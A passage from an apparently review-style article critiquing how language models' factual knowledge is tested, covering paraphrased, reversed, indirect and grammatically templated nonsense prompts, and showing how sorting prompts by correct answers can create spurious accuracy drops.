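The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence of an internal model than it seems, because a bare association between "Bobby Paterson" and "Love and Money" would be enough to pick the right band from a list, even if the model had stored nothing about who formed it. And a fact that a model can complete only in its original passage behaves just like memorised wording. In this study, "encoded" means only that the information is present, not that the model can use it consistently, which an internal model of the fact requires.

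The definitions alone also create part of the gap. If a model passed each prompt for 93% of facts, with its failures spread at random, it would pass at least one of two encoding prompts for 99.5% of facts but all four knowledge questions for only 75%. Real failures are not random, and their concentration on rare facts and reverse questions supports the researchers' explanation, but a tester should also compare the questions one by one. The passage may also help a model guess. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro choose facts that are hard to guess from the passage, but measuring the guess rate would be a stronger safeguard.

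Rewording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and the casual questions. The comparisons used overall success rates, which can hide changes in individual answers, so this result may not contradict ParaRel and Yu and colleagues. If a model fails on 50 facts in one wording and on 50 different facts in the other, the rates are equal although 100 answers have changed. The casual questions were also clear and natural, unlike paraphrases designed to cause errors. Ordinary rewording apparently has little effect on a model's average score.

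### Describing the subject instead of naming it

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested models on reworded versions of 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase and once with indirect references, which describe the question's key subjects through a related property or event. Models that rely on having seen the exam during training should do worse on the new versions. Average accuracy fell from 0.615 on the original questions to 0.564 on the paraphrases and 0.545 on the indirect references.

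| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.677 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.260 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.677 | 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.833 | 0.698 | 0.688 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.564 | 0.545 |

One problem with the averages is DeepSeek-R1's score of close to 0.25, which is what random guessing among four options would yield. That is implausibly low for a strong model. Reddy and Karmakar attribute it to an unusual form of memorisation, but a problem with how its answers were read seems at least as likely. Either way, its small drop in accuracy doesn't show how rewording affects it, because a model near chance has little accuracy to lose.

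GPT-4o, however, did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. But the improvement may not be real, because a second table, which lists the results by subject, gives an average of 0.660 for the original questions instead of 0.615. Both tables give the same average for the indirect references, so the drop on those is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

The discrepancy seems to come from GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores on the original questions. These are the only scores in the table by model that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the table by subject is right, the two models averaged about 0.69 on the original questions, so GPT-4o's 0.677 on the paraphrases may not be an improvement.

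The average accuracy of the remaining three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, fell from 0.760 to 0.635 on the paraphrases and 0.643 on the indirect references. Questions that described the subject indirectly were therefore no harder for them than questions that were simply reworded. With about 100 questions, the margin of error for a single model's accuracy is around ten points either way, so differences between individual models mean little.

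The cause of the drop is also unclear. A rewriting model can leave out a detail, make a question vaguer or make a wrong option more attractive, and Reddy and Karmakar do not report checking for this. The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and moral scenarios, where a small change in the description of a case can change the answer. Reddy and Karmakar point out that some subjects in these areas are also among those whose questions appear most often online. But the match is loose, since the humanities had the lowest overall rate of such questions in their web search, at 10.3%, and the rate for each subject is based on only nine questions.

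Indirect references make a question harder because the model also has to work out who or what the description refers to. The question about Pippi Longstocking's creator tests two facts, like the questions Yang and colleagues used to study how models combine facts. A tester should also ask separately who created Pippi Longstocking. If the model doesn't know, its failure on the longer question doesn't show whether it knows where Lindgren was born. The description can also contain a new cue to the answer, so it needs the same controls for guessing as a name.

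### When the prompt contains another answer

Wording can have a much larger effect if the prompt contains a competing answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on 31 open models. They began each prompt with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model can answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London).

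According to the paper's abstract, phrasing alone can change a model's reliance on memorised answers by up to 80 percentage points, though the detailed results include a change of 95 points. When the false statement was followed by a plain question, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases. When it was followed by the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the figure rose to 95%, or 71% without "Of course". In the older GPT-2 models, the wording changed the figure by only 7 to 16 points.

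The wording affected which of two available answers the model preferred, but the experiment doesn't show that rewording makes a model forget a capital. Without the false statement, all but the smallest models named at least 85% of the capitals correctly. The rewording also changed more than a normal paraphrase does, since it turned a question into an unfinished sentence, and "Of course" may suggest that the speaker is correcting an obvious mistake.

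In trivia tests, the prompt should not contain other statements of the fact, including the model's own earlier answers. If a tester asks for Tom Cruise's mother and then, in the same conversation, for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the conversation already contains the answer, and Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. Each version of a question should therefore start a new conversation. The tester should also ask each version several times and combine the results by a rule chosen in advance.

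### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

A different answer to a reworded question is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if both versions have the same correct answer. To check the paraphrases in ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues showed graduate students pairs of sentences and asked whether they meant the same thing. They included 156 candidate paraphrases and 61 control pairs, which had the same subject and object but a different relation and should have been rejected. The students agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the candidates and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers asked the students to look again at any pair on which they disagreed. The controls are still useful because they would reveal annotators who accept every pair.

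A language model can check the paraphrases in larger sets. Yu and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reject any paraphrase that added a condition or changed a person, time, place, number or relationship. It accepted 87.5% of the paraphrases that their system wrote for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Two other models accepted 83.7% and 85.8%. Human annotators checked paraphrases of 100 of the questions and accepted 83.0%. These rates are similar, but the models and annotators may have rejected different paraphrases, so a tester should compare their judgements item by item.

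Paraphrases need checking, because between 12% and 17% of these apparently changed the meaning. If GPT-4o's versions of the MMLU questions had been equally unreliable, that could have accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. A model that paraphrases more accurately may produce near-copies, which are a weak test of whether wording matters. Qwen3-4B's paraphrases kept the meaning 98.3% of the time but scored only 0.40 on the researchers' measure of variety, compared with 0.93 for those from the researchers' own system.

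Even a faithful paraphrase can be harder to understand than the original question. To check for this, testers can put a sentence stating the fact before the paraphrased question. If the model still gets it wrong, the problem is probably the question. Testers can also write new questions that cannot be in any training data and paraphrase them in the same way. If accuracy falls as much on these as on well-known quiz questions, the paraphrasing has made the questions harder, and memorised wording is not needed to explain the drop. The model that writes the paraphrases should not be one of the models in the test.

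### Making sure a reverse question has one answer

Many facts, like the location of Paris, have one answer when the question is asked in one direction and several when it is reversed. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, measures consistency only for relations in which each subject has a single correct object. Even these relations may not be suitable for testing backwards because, as Elazar and colleagues note, asking for the subject would allow more than one answer. A model could then give different answers without contradicting itself.

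Invented facts avoid the problem. Each description in Berglund and colleagues' data refers to only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out. With real facts, the tester can choose a relation that is unique in both directions, such as a country and its capital, or add a detail to the question. For example, WikiProfile includes the fact that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films may have premiered there too, so the reverse question asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the festival.

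Calderon and colleagues then had a model with access to Google Search answer each question, and discarded the fact if the search turned up several answers or the question needed clarification. A check that the forward and reverse questions formed a proper pair, and that neither was trivial, removed 31.5% of the facts, and the search removed another 13.1%. The researchers also inspected 237 facts by hand because four leading models had all failed at least one question about each, which could indicate a mistake in the fact or its questions. They found such mistakes in 43 cases.

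The added detail can give the answer away. A model that associates Cortellesi with *There's Still Tomorrow* could name the film without storing anything about the festival. To check for this, the tester can leave out the festival and ask only for a film that Cortellesi directed. If the model names the same film, its answer to the full question is no evidence that it can recall the film from the festival. The question then needs a less revealing detail, such as the film's year or language.

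## Nonsense prompts that keep the grammar of a real question

Unlike rewordings, which keep a question's meaning, disfluent prompts such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" keep only its syntactic template. If a model still gives the answer to the original question, it can't have reached it by understanding the prompt.

Shaib and colleagues presented the main study of such prompts at NeurIPS in 2025. Their experiments show that a model can learn to associate the form of a prompt with a domain. In their famous example, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question about Paris, but even the models that the researchers had trained to associate templates with domains gave the expected answer to only 7% to 28% of the disfluent prompts.

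### Writing the five kinds of prompt

The researchers begin with an exact prompt, worded as in the training data, and derive four others from it. The table shows these prompts for the question about Paris and for an unfinished sentence, taken from their main experiment, that the model should complete with "France".

| Prompt | What changes | Question | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | "Where is Paris located?" | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
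| Synonym | The words | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonym | The words and the meaning | "Where is Paris undefined?" | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
| Disfluent | The words, with no meaning left | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |
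| Paraphrase | The words and the template | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and" |

To write a disfluent prompt, a tester labels each word of the exact prompt with its part of speech, then replaces every word except the name with a random word that has the same label. In one unfinished sentence, "Paris" is followed by a verb, adverb, past participle, "to", verb, determiner, adjective, noun and preposition. Shaib and colleagues wrote two prompts by hand, had Claude Sonnet write the rest, and then checked and adjusted them. For the 2026 study *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 part-of-speech templates of six to ten words, then for varied sentences that fit each one. They discarded templates with fewer than five sentences. Software that labels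 parts of speech, such as spaCy, can check that the sentences match their templates.

The result depends on how detailed the labels are. "Where" and "quickly" are both adverbs, but the labels that Shaib and colleagues used in their experiments put question words in a separate category, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has a different template from "Where is Paris located?". It is hard to keep a question word in such a short prompt without producing another grammatical question, such as "Why is Paris buttered?". This is easier to avoid in longer prompts.

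Two antonyms in the same sentence can also cancel out. Something that lacks a detachment from France is connected with France, so the antonym sentence in the table means roughly the same as the exact one. A model that completes it with "France" may have processed its meaning correctly. It would be safer to reverse a single word, as in "Paris is generally understood to lack a fundamental association with", so that "France" is clearly wrong.

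The synonym and antonym sentences both keep "is", "to" and "a" from the exact sentence, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". If a model does badly only on the disfluent version, the reason could be the missing "is" and "a". A tester can check this with a version that keeps all three words and randomises the rest, such as "Paris is bleakly frozen to have a purple happiness with".

### Putting one domain's template around another domain's facts

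The disfluent prompt still contains "Paris", so the model could answer "France" from the name alone. Shaib and colleagues therefore added a cross-domain test, which keeps the name but uses a template from another domain. They call a prompt in-domain if its template is the one the model learned to associate with the fact's domain during training.

They define a template τ as spuriously predictive of a domain d if it is much more frequent in that domain than in the training data as a whole, so that P(τ | d) is far larger than P(τ). Suppose 20% of questions about countries have a certain template, compared with 0.1% of all questions, and 0.4% of all questions are about countries. Then the share of questions with this template that are about countries is:

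P(d | τ) = P(τ | d) × P(d) / P(τ) = 0.20 × 0.004 / 0.001 = 0.80

A model that has learned this can do well in training by favouring countries whenever the template appears, regardless of the words.

What counts as a cross-domain error depends on the prompt. "France" is a wrong answer to "What food do they eat in Paris?" because the question is about food. In the main experiment, however, the templates are vague statements of association, and the expected answer stays the same. For example, the template for musical genres includes "evidently shares an established relationship with". When the tester puts Paris into this template, the expected answer is still "France", and any other answer is an error.

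### Training models to connect templates with domains

For the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. Each size came in a base version and an Instruct version, which was also trained to follow instructions. They trained all six models further on 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. The examples covered 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre, across places, people, organisations and creative works. They treated each relation as a domain and gave it a single template of its own.

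The table gives the Instruct models' accuracy, with the in-domain figure first and the cross-domain figure second.

| Model size | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

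In-domain accuracy on exact, synonym and antonym prompts was 0.90 to 0.94. With another domain's template, it fell by 0.37 to 0.54. The base models showed the same pattern, and the average fall on exact prompts across all six models was 0.51. Larger models handled in-domain paraphrases much better, but their accuracy fell no less when the domain changed.

In-domain accuracy was much lower on the disfluent prompts, at 0.13 to 0.24 for the Instruct models and 0.07 to 0.28 for the base models. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe's article for MIT News, says that models "often" still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense, which fits the results for the antonym prompts but not the disfluent ones.

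The correct answers to disfluent prompts don't seem to come from the template either. When Shaib and colleagues switched to another domain's template, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in all six models, whereas it should have fallen if the template were producing the answers. An association between the entity's name and the answer explains this better, since the name is present in both cases. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. The facts came from the LAMA collection, which contains many guessable answers, and the researchers didn't subtract a guess rate.

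The falls on the other prompts are harder to dismiss, but what they measure is less clear than it seems. The researchers made the training sentences neutral so that their meaning would not reveal the domain. Nothing in the meaning of the country sentence shows that the answer should be a country, so during training a model could learn which fact to supply only from the sentence's form and its subject. When it then sees Paris in the genre sentence, the meaning gives it no reason to answer "France", and a person who had memorised the same examples might also hesitate.

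Some of the cross-domain errors are also reasonable. In a random sample of seven from the 7B Instruct model, the researchers expected the United Kingdom's "fundamental association" to be with London, and the model wrote "England". Asked to continue a sentence that linked Catalonia "with its corresponding", it wrote "province" instead of "Spain". For a nonsense prompt that ended with "Langarud County violently evaporates inside", the expected answer was "Iran", but the model wrote "a white light", which arguably fits the sentence better.

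### Five profiles

Shaib and colleagues don't rely on any single kind of prompt. They describe the pattern of results that each type of behaviour should produce, which they call a profile. The main ones are:

| Behaviour | In-domain, meaning kept (exact, synonym) | In-domain, meaning broken (antonym, disfluent) | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | High, including on paraphrases | Low | Same pattern as in-domain |
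| Memorised prompt | High on exact only | Low | Not needed to detect it |
| Entity association | High | High | High on everything |
| Link between words and a domain | High | Low | Low on everything |
| Template-domain association | High | High | Much lower |

A model with an entity association should answer "France" to every version in both domains. A model that relies on the template should also answer the in-domain nonsense correctly, but fail when the template changes. The words-and-domain profile differs from the template profile only on the meaning-broken prompts, so only those prompts can distinguish the two.

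The "correct" profile is a lower standard than having an internal model of the fact. It requires the language model to answer reworded questions and to stop answering when the question becomes nonsense, but not to reverse the fact or use it for anything else.

The specially trained OLMo-2 models don't fully match any row. Their drops in cross-domain scores and their high antonym scores fit an association between template and domain, while their low disfluent scores fit a link between words and a domain. The antonym scores would normally decide between the two, but they may not here, because if the other antonym prompts resembled the one in the table, the models could have answered them from their meaning or from the small words they shared with the exact prompts. The experiment therefore shows that these models connected something about the form of the sentences with a domain, but it doesn't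 establish that this was the sequence of parts of speech.

The researchers also give a formal score, and it has the same problem. For each domain, they add the average probability of the expected answer on meaning-kept prompts to the average on meaning-broken prompts:

R(d) = average P(answer | meaning broken) + average P(answer | meaning kept)

They then require high performance on the meaning-kept prompts and a large gap between the in-domain and cross-domain scores. Using accuracies in place of probabilities, the 13B Instruct model scores:

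- In-domain: (0.93 + 0.13)/2 + (0.94 + 0.93)/2 = 0.530 + 0.935 = 1.465
- Cross-domain: (0.56 + 0.24)/2 + (0.40 + 0.42)/2 = 0.400 + 0.410 = 0.810

Prompts that still make sense account for 0.525 of the 0.655 gap, or 80%. A model can meet both conditions even if it hardly ever answers nonsense. Shaib and colleagues call the conditions necessary but not sufficient, and the full profile is the stricter test.

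### Testing models that others have trained

The researchers could not choose which templates went with which domain in models they had not trained themselves, so they used FlanV2, a collection of training examples that puts questions and answers into a fixed set of templates. The main results come from two of its tasks. In Sentiment140, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In E-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each exact template also has a synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrased version, so n items and m exact templates produce n × m × 4 further prompts.

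The researchers didn't know how often each item and template had occurred together in training, so they used the model's own answers as a substitute. They counted a combination of item and exact template as in-domain if the model answered it correctly, and as cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. They dropped items that the model got right with every template, because these had no cross-domain counterpart.

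| Task and model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Sentiment140, Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Sentiment140, GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| Sentiment140, GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
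| E-SNLI, OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| E-SNLI, Llama-4-Maverick | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| E-SNLI, GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| E-SNLI, GPT-4o | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o rely on template-domain associations. They interpret Llama-4-Maverick's almost unchanged E-SNLI scores as entity association.

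Some of these scores appear to be based on very few items. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the Sentiment140 scores suggest they are small. All four of GPT-4o's in-domain scores match multiples of 1/16 (11/16 is 0.69, for example), and all four of its cross-domain scores match multiples of 1/14. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit eighths and ninths, and Llama-4-Maverick's fit sixths and ninths. Larger sets would be unlikely to produce such simple fractions every time. The filter may be responsible, since a strong model probably gets most tweets right with every template and so loses most of its items.

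If those are the real numbers, GPT-4o's fall from 0.69 to 0.36 on synonym prompts is a fall from 11 of 16 to 5 of 14. If the template made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. GPT-4o-mini's fall from 8 of 8 to 4 of 9 would occur by chance less often, about one time in thirty, but it is one of many comparisons.

Several of the scores also make little sense as measures of understanding. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o got 0.89 with a nonsense instruction but only 0.44 with a synonym of the real one. The researchers searched each reply for the expected label, so perhaps the synonym prompt led GPT-4o to word its answer differently. GPT-4o could also have scored well on nonsense without using a learned template. In the paper's printed Sentiment140 examples, the prompt still contains the whole tweet and the three possible labels, so a model could reasonably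 infer what to do. The nonsense question about Paris doesn't list possible answers.

The antonym prompts have a similar difficulty. One of them was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", about a tweet marked positive. GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral", which is correct. The test counts only "positive" as a match, so a model can score low because it understood the question.

Two more tasks in the appendix give mixed results. GPT-4o's scores came closest to the template-domain profile when it summarised news articles. Its accuracy fell from 0.81 in-domain to 0.38 out-of-domain on synonym prompts, from 0.63 to 0.25 on antonym prompts, and from 0.52 to 0.25 on disfluent prompts. But GPT-4o-mini's antonym score on the same task rose from 0.47 to 0.70, and GPT-4o's antonym score hardly changed on a common-sense task.

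### Why sorting by correct answers creates a fall

Counting a prompt as in-domain because the model answered it correctly also introduces selection bias. Easier combinations of item and wording are more likely to end up in the in-domain group. When the tester rewords the prompts, that group will do better even if the model has never connected a template with a domain.

In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, the model has a 0.9 probability of answering each prompt in one half correctly and a 0.3 probability for each prompt in the other half. Rewording doesn't change these probabilities. The tester asks each prompt once and sorts the prompts by whether the model answered correctly.

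| Group | Easy prompts (0.9) | Hard prompts (0.3) | Expected correct after rewording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, so "in-domain" | 45 | 15 | 45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3 = 45 of 60 | 0.75 |
| Answered incorrectly, so "cross-domain" | 5 | 35 | 5 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.3 = 15 of 40 | 0.375 |

Accuracy falls by 0.375 although there is no template effect at all. This happens to be almost exactly OLMo-2-7B's fall on the Sentiment140 synonym prompts, from 0.85 to 0.48. In general, if the success rates of the prompts have mean μ and variance σ², the expected fall is:

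fall = σ² / (μ(1 − μ))

In the example, this is 0.09 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.375. The fall is zero only if all prompts are equally difficult. Models are often sensitive to wording, as the ParaRel results showed, so some fall is almost inevitable.

The size of this artificial fall depends on how similar the new prompt is to the one used for sorting. A synonym prompt is probably about as difficult as the exact prompt it comes from. A nonsense prompt may be equally difficult for every item, in which case the fall disappears. If sorting alone causes the fall, it should be large on synonym prompts and small or absent on nonsense prompts. If there is a template-domain association, there should be a fall on nonsense prompts too, because they keep the template.

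OLMo-2-7B's scores fit the sorting explanation better. On synonym prompts, they fell by 0.37 for Sentiment140 and 0.15 for E-SNLI, but on disfluent prompts they fell by only 0.01 and 0.02. This model matters most because it is the only one of the four that the researchers could confirm was trained on these tasks.

The profile offers some protection against the effects of sorting, because sorting can't make a model good at nonsense in general. A model that usually answers in-domain nonsense correctly but usually fails on the same items in another template would be better evidence than one whose accuracy only falls on sensible prompts. GPT-4o's summaries partly show this pattern. But each of those prompts presumably still included the article, and an article that is easy to summarise will stay easy under a nonsense instruction. Sorting could therefore have produced some of that fall too.

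It is better to decide which prompts are in-domain without looking at the model's answers. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, a tester can count how often a template occurs in each domain. For a closed model, a tester may be able to run the same procedure on invented templates that no training set could have connected with the task. Any fall on the invented templates shows roughly how large a fall sorting alone produces, so only a larger fall on the real templates is evidence of an association.

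A simple trivia test can shuffle the nonsense instead of sorting. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" and "Clouded Paris quickly sit?" contain the same words, but only the first keeps the grammatical order of the real question. Suppose a model names the right country for 60 of 200 cities with the ordered nonsense and for 56 with the shuffled nonsense. Word order would account for about 2 percentage points, and the city's name or guessing could explain nearly all the rest. If the figures were 60 and 10, word order would be a much more likely cause. Using several sets of random words reduces the risk that a word hinting at a place skews the result.

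### Evidence that doesn't depend on sorting

The experiment with specially trained OLMo-2 models avoids the sorting problem because the researchers chose which template went with which relation. Difficulty could still vary between relations and templates, but the average fall of 0.51 on exact prompts is too consistent across six models to result from how they grouped the answers. The experiment shows that training can make a fact much easier to elicit with one sentence form than with another.

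It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Giving every relation exactly one template creates the strongest possible link, whereas people ask about countries in many ways. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025) varied the strength of a similar link. They invented 20,000 people and let each person's surname determine a fact about them, such as their birth city, with probability ρ, and otherwise chose the fact at random. As they raised ρ from 0 to 1, small models trained on these profiles became less accurate even about people in their training data. The models also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about people they had never seen. Models with up to a billion weights did no better than smaller ones.

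This is only indirect evidence about templates, because a surname is a cue in the name rather than in the grammar. If templates behave the same way, their effect depends on how lopsided the training data is, so anyone testing a finished model has to measure the effect rather than assume it.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they don't know whether either model was trained on FlanV2. They also acknowledge that they didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Zewe adds that the team has not yet tried any remedies but is considering training data with a wider variety of templates. The study also found that the form of a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it.

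### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models released in 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4o. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a related paper, tested newer models, including OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-27B, on mathematics, medicine and reasoning questions. It reports that prompts unrelated to the task could work as well as prompts that software had tuned for it, and sometimes better. Irrelevant text around an intact question evidently need not hurt performance much, which is another reason to give little weight to a correct answer when only the instruction is nonsense.

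*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests changes in vocabulary and grammar separately, whereas Shaib and colleagues' paraphrases combine them. The researchers tested 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion weights on two altered versions of each question. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A trivia tester could do the same. If a model still answers "Which company makes the Fiat Multipla?" correctly when synonyms replace some of its words, but fails on "The Fiat Multipla is made by which company?", the grammar is a more likely cause than the vocabulary.

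A rerun of a different test suggests that a replication of the nonsense-prompt test should check whether the result depends on ambiguous items. The earlier study added irrelevant details to mathematics problems and presented the resulting errors as evidence of pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The original result reappeared only when the test included problems in which the added details might reasonably have mattered. Without those problems, the effect was far smaller.

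## Checking whether the nonsense could be sensibly understood

Someone who receives the message "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" might guess that autocorrect had garbled a question about where Paris is, and reply "France". If a language model repairs the question in the same way, its answer is a sign of understanding, and the tester would be wrong to count it as a failure.

The disfluent prompt about Paris keeps only the name and the order of the parts of speech. The rival explanation, that the model repairs the prompt into a sensible question, therefore depends on how much meaning these two can convey.

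### What structure can carry

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" (1871) describes "slithy toves" that "gyre and gimble in the wabe". Readers can tell that toves are things and that gyring is something they do, because Carroll kept ordinary English grammar around the invented words. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) shows that language models can make sense of much more of such text than people can. Given a long enough passage in this style, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

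Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested whether a model could recover the meaning of nonsense text made from 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and transcribed speech. They replaced the stem of each content word with a random invented string, but kept endings such as "-ed", punctuation, numbers and function words such as "the" and "of". They told GPT-5.1 what they had done and asked for a translation. The translations had an average similarity of 0.59 to the originals and 0.43 to random passages of the same genre, where 1 means identical. The closest match, at 0.99, was from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. But one unpublished student essay reached 0.92, so recovery doesn't require a memorised original.

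The researchers also varied what they left in the text:

| Version of the passages | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced by "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard version, with invented words | 0.589 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Capital letters and numbers removed | 0.476 |

The invented words contributed almost nothing. Much of the recoverable meaning came from the function words, numbers and capitals, and a disfluent prompt has few of these. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no function words at all, and its random words are real ones that suggest meanings other than the original. It also has only four words, whereas the passages averaged 557 tokens, and translations improved as the model saw more sentences. So short a prompt could mean too many things. For example, "Never leave Paris disappointed" has the same sequence of parts of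 speech but has nothing to do with location.

According to Lupyan and Yang, base models cannot do the task, instruction-tuned models without reasoning do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. The OLMo-2 models that Shaib and colleagues trained were not reasoning models, so repair from structure is unlikely to explain the few nonsense prompts those models answered as expected. That explanation is more plausible for the reasoning models of 2026.

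### What a surviving name adds

A single name can supply much of the meaning that sentence structure alone doesn't convey. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a recent online post asking whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw and replaced its content words with nonsense, changing "Netherlands" to "Splud". OpenAI's o3 translated the result as a question about the safety of the flavouring MSG in the United States. When they restored "Netherlands" and changed nothing else, o3 produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef counts as raw meat, which is very close to the original.

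"Paris" could help in the same way, but the name in the Dutch post helped clarify a long passage around it. In a four-word prompt, the name has to supply nearly all the meaning. The model would have to guess what people usually ask about Paris, which is hard to distinguish from an entity association.

Models can make sense of garbled text more easily when part of the prompt is intact. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) garbled short texts and then asked clear questions about them. One set of texts described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory, and another contained 100 simple mathematics problems. For each text, a program searched for a string that looks like gibberish but that two small models could translate back. The researchers compared these strings with a simpler garbling made by shuffling the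 words and inserting exclamation marks. The table shows the average accuracy of five other models, including GPT-4o.

| Text the model saw | Questions about invented things | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gibberish found by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The search selected strings that models can decode, so the shuffled text better shows how they handle ordinary garbling. With shuffled text, the models still answered about half of the questions about invented things. Picking out the right keyword was often enough to answer these questions, but much less often enough to solve the mathematics problems, which may explain the lower scores in mathematics. The clear question also helped. As the models read it, their internal representation of the gibberish moved closer to that of the original text.

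Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 gibberish instructions paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, winning 49.7% of comparisons between their replies. This is weaker evidence that the models understood the gibberish, because training on the answers alone also taught them a good deal. On a separate set of tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training with gibberish instructions and 0.582 after training on the answers alone.

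A disfluent trivia prompt garbles the question and contains no other text, so it gives the model far less help in repairing the nonsense into a sensible question than the prompts in either experiment. Such repair is a more serious rival explanation for the tweet-labelling results in the previous section, because those prompts left the tweet and the labels intact.

Models can also cope with damaged text without special training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small models only on undamaged number sequences, and the models could still continue damaged ones correctly. In five existing language models, a simple classifier could partly predict from the first layer's activity whether the model would fail on a damaged prompt, ranking a failure and a success correctly about 78% of the time. But Garg and Beck counted correct answers as repairs, and they note that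 stored knowledge may have contributed in the existing models. Their measure would therefore count "France" as a repair even if it came from an entity association.

### Nonsense that people can make sense of

Testers can also overestimate how meaningless their prompts are. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections of implausible, impossible or nonsensical sentences built by other researchers. They asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to invent a situation in which each sentence would make sense. People then rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then with an invented situation.

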